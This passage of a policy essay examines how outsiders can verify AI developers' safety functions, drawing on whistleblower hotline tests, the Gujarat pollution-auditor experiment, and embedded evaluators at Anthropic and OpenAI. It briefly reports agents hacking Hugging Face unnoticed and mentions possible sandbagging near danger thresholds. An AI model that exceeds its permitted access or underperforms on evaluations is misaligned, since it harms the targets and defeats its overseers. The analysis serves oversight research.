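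Soltes also found that 13 percent of the companies explicitly discouraged callers from staying anonymous. These companies were more likely to have recent regulatory violations, and a model predicted that they had weaker internal controls. So outsiders could learn something about a company's compliance from the wording of its public code of conduct, perhaps because nobody was rewarding companies for that wording.

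An answer from a hotline doesn't mean the company will investigate. Soltes quotes a manager at the security company ADT, who wrote that its hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year and that before 2014 nobody adequately investigated the ones worth pursuing. The sample probably also makes the average hotline look better than it is, because large firms are more likely to have compliance departments.

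A hotline can pass a covert test even if the employees it is meant for don't know about it. Soltes cites a *New York Times* report on 21st Century Fox in which people familiar with the company said there had been no discussion of having a hotline. The company replied that it had had one for more than a decade but had only recently begun to "highlight" it to employees. A researcher who called the number might still have found that it worked.

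Covert tests carry legal risks. Harvard's lawyers worried that false reports could count as fraudulent misrepresentation, so Soltes wrote his messages as questions, with words like "suppose," and agreed not to name the companies. A public authority would have more freedom. Soltes suggests that the FBI call a company's hotline before prosecutors decide on charges.

A regulator could do the same with the anonymous reporting channel that California's SB 53 requires of AI developers. With the board's permission, it could also slip a risk assessment with a serious error into the review process to see whether anyone objects. An unannounced drill could test OpenAI's rule that staff should pause a run within 30 minutes unless they can show the alarm is false. The company could game any of these tests if someone warned the staff, so very few people should know the date.

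### Reports and incidents

Incident counts can be a misleading test of whether a safety function prevents incidents. Like complaint counts, they can rise simply because employees feel safer reporting.

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analyzed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 US public companies. They summarized a 2018 version of the study in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Companies differ greatly in how actively they use their reporting systems, and the table shows what accompanied a one standard deviation increase in use.

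| Period | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Following year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Following three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

Companies with more reports faced fewer lawsuits. If they had received more reports mainly because they had more problems, they should have faced more lawsuits, so an outsider shouldn't treat a high number of reports as a bad sign by itself.

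The study doesn't establish that the reports prevented lawsuits. Stubben and Welch found that active users were more profitable, and that companies with weak corporate governance were less likely to be active users. Well-managed companies may both encourage reports and get sued less for other reasons. Fewer lawsuits also don't necessarily mean less misconduct, because a company that settles grievances quietly could face fewer suits without changing anyone's behavior.

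A company can easily reduce the number of reports it receives. In an article on the website of the hotline company NAVEX Global (2018), the researchers wrote that many executive teams had a "goal" of zero reports, and that a company can reach it by not telling employees that the system exists. If regulators rewarded high numbers instead, companies could encourage trivial reports.

For AI developers, a better measure is who discovers serious incidents first, and how quickly. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) states that OpenAI was unaware of the attack while its agents were carrying it out. One such case could be bad luck, but if outsiders are usually the first to discover a developer's serious incidents, its monitoring is weak. A developer can make its record look better by defining "incident" narrowly, so an auditor should also check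 a sample of the events staff chose not to count.

### Audits and who pays for them

A full audit can combine all these tests. The auditor examines records, talks to staff, repeats some of the company's measurements and judges whether the company meets a standard. The usual weakness is that the auditor's income depends on the company it examines, as with the certifiers in the original version of California's SB 813.

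The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential have had to hire outside auditors since 1996. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Despite these rules, plants could buy an audit for less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were evidently making up their numbers.

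Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. Their experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. Half of the plants, chosen at random, came under new rules:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a flat fee that covered the cost of measuring;
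- an independent agency repeated 20 percent of the readings without warning;
- in the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to make such a false report. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction.

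Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. But because Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The plants also had reason to care about an honest reading, because the regulator often punished them when it had evidence of extreme pollution. A truthful audit would probably accomplish less where nobody acts on it.

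An AI audit is harder to check than a pollution reading. A second technician can sample the same chimney, but two experts may reasonably disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Parts of the Gujarat arrangement would still work for AI. For example, a second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of a developer's safety tests, and a regulator could look for models that repeatedly score just below a danger threshold. Illinois's audit duty, which begins in 2028, would be a natural place to try these checks.

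### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

In July and August 2026, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the first visit lasted two days. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, after they questioned how it had compiled the data and pointed out that the data were incomplete. They received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Three people couldn't read all of that, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as "often-unreliable."

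The investigators had substantial access to the models' behavior, but this access revealed little about OpenAI's safety function. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13, and excluded its own inquiry into the incident and its planned repairs. The investigators therefore had no mandate to find out whether anyone at OpenAI had warned about the test environment beforehand, or who had decided to go ahead. METR and Redwood's later review of OpenAI's internal systems also focused more on technical protections than on who had the power to insist on them.

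METR took no payment for the investigation, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

The investigators also disclose that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Paying METR from a central fund wouldn't solve this problem, because METR depends on developers for access rather than for a fee, as auditors in Gujarat did with the plants. A legal right to investigate would help.

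### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, explained why evaluators need such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside evaluators had often received only the finished model, shortly before release. By then a model might already have done harm inside the company, and many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model.

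Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving the AI evaluator METR employee-level access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* dates the announcement to October 15 and reports that six METR employees received office space and access to internal tools. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

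OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes more of the terms.

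| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Broadly like that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected safety tests |
| Publication | No prior approval, and Anthropic can ask for removals only in narrow categories | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

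Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. According to Boise State Public Radio, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Von Arx pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Under these terms, an employee would have trouble confidentially reporting that managers had overruled the safety team.

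OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to talk to other employees. But it had also fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, they could make the remaining staff more cautious about talking to outsiders.

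The four assessors at OpenAI have different jobs. METR will examine misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within that limit. OpenAI acknowledged that this is "less expansive" than what METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

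Some terms of the agreements would be awkward for a company that wanted only a good reputation. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the unredacted report. Apollo can also explain how redactions limited its findings.

Apollo and Transluce couldn't finish before 2027 on these schedules, so in December 2026 it was too early to judge the program by its results. Most of the assessments concern models, tests and monitoring. Even if they go well, they may show that OpenAI's monitoring misses certain behavior without showing whether the people who run the monitoring can stop a launch. METR's work at Anthropic comes closer to testing the safety function, because METR can publish assessments of the company's safety practices and handling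 of incidents.

### Levels of assurance

"Independent evaluation" can mean anything from a week with a finished model to months inside the company, so several groups have tried to define levels. Anthropic has three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Those in the highest tier, which so far includes only METR, have nearly the same access as an employee.

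These tiers describe what an evaluator may see, not how confident a reader can be in the result. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to describe that confidence. The lowest level is an audit of particular systems over a limited time. The highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

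Levels like these would help the public compare audits. Without them, two developers could truthfully announce that independent experts had assessed their models, even if one group of experts had seen far more than the other. But if a law rewarded a particular level, companies would have reason to meet its formal requirements as cheaply as possible. The label should therefore depend partly on things the company doesn't control, such as whether a second auditor reached the same result. Transluce plans to report the conditions it works under using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which would at least let readers see what the label is based on.

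### Trade secrets

Developers have good reason to worry about outsiders seeing their training methods and unreleased models, which competitors, criminals and foreign governments might want. Outside evaluators can be careless. METR (2026) reported that one of its researchers left an application exposed to the internet for several days, and that attackers stole a key to METR's account for publicly available models. It also disclosed that some sensitive model output had been accessible in principle, though it believes the attackers did not reach it.

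Secrecy is a reason to control where evaluators work more than a reason to keep them out. Evaluators who use the company's computers in its offices don't need to take secrets away, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have arranged for this. A company can also protect its secrets without having the final say over what the public learns. When Anthropic published a report on whether its model Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, it gave METR the full version. METR (2026) then told the public whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for removing material.

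Many of the records most useful for judging a safety function contain few technical secrets. An auditor can learn that managers overruled a safety officer three times, and how long each decision took, without learning how the model works. If a developer cites trade secrecy to withhold even these records, outsiders have some reason to be suspicious.

### Too few auditors

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared its arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but Krell pointed out that those banks get whole teams of examiners and that regulators have decades of experience with them. METR has money, having raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but training people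 who understand both frontier models and audits takes time, and the companies they would audit also want to hire them.

A small team can still learn a lot by sampling. Suppose a company made 200 launch and training decisions in a year and improperly overruled its safety staff in 10 of them. An auditor who examined 40 decisions at random would find at least one of the 10 about 90 percent of the time. This works only if the list of decisions is complete and the auditor chooses the sample, because a company that picked the 40 itself could leave out all 10.

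Using large consulting firms would increase the number of auditors but create conflicts of interest. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture may do careful work anyway, but if it displeases Anthropic, it could lose the joint business as well as its evaluation fee.

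### Audits that become symbolic

An audit is a compliance structure, so it too can become symbolic. This had already happened in Gujarat before the experiment. The regulator believed that the audits were inaccurate, so its review of them was "mostly pro forma." The plants went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator didn't follow up on them, but they lost and the audits continued.

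Gujarat also shows that such a system can recover once someone checks the auditors. A regulator could apply the rule from the start of this section to AI auditors too. A published damaging finding is informative because a merely symbolic auditor would avoid publishing one, whereas an auditor with only favorable findings may have had only good clients. The regulator would learn even more from whether the company invited that auditor back and whether it fixed the problem before the next visit.
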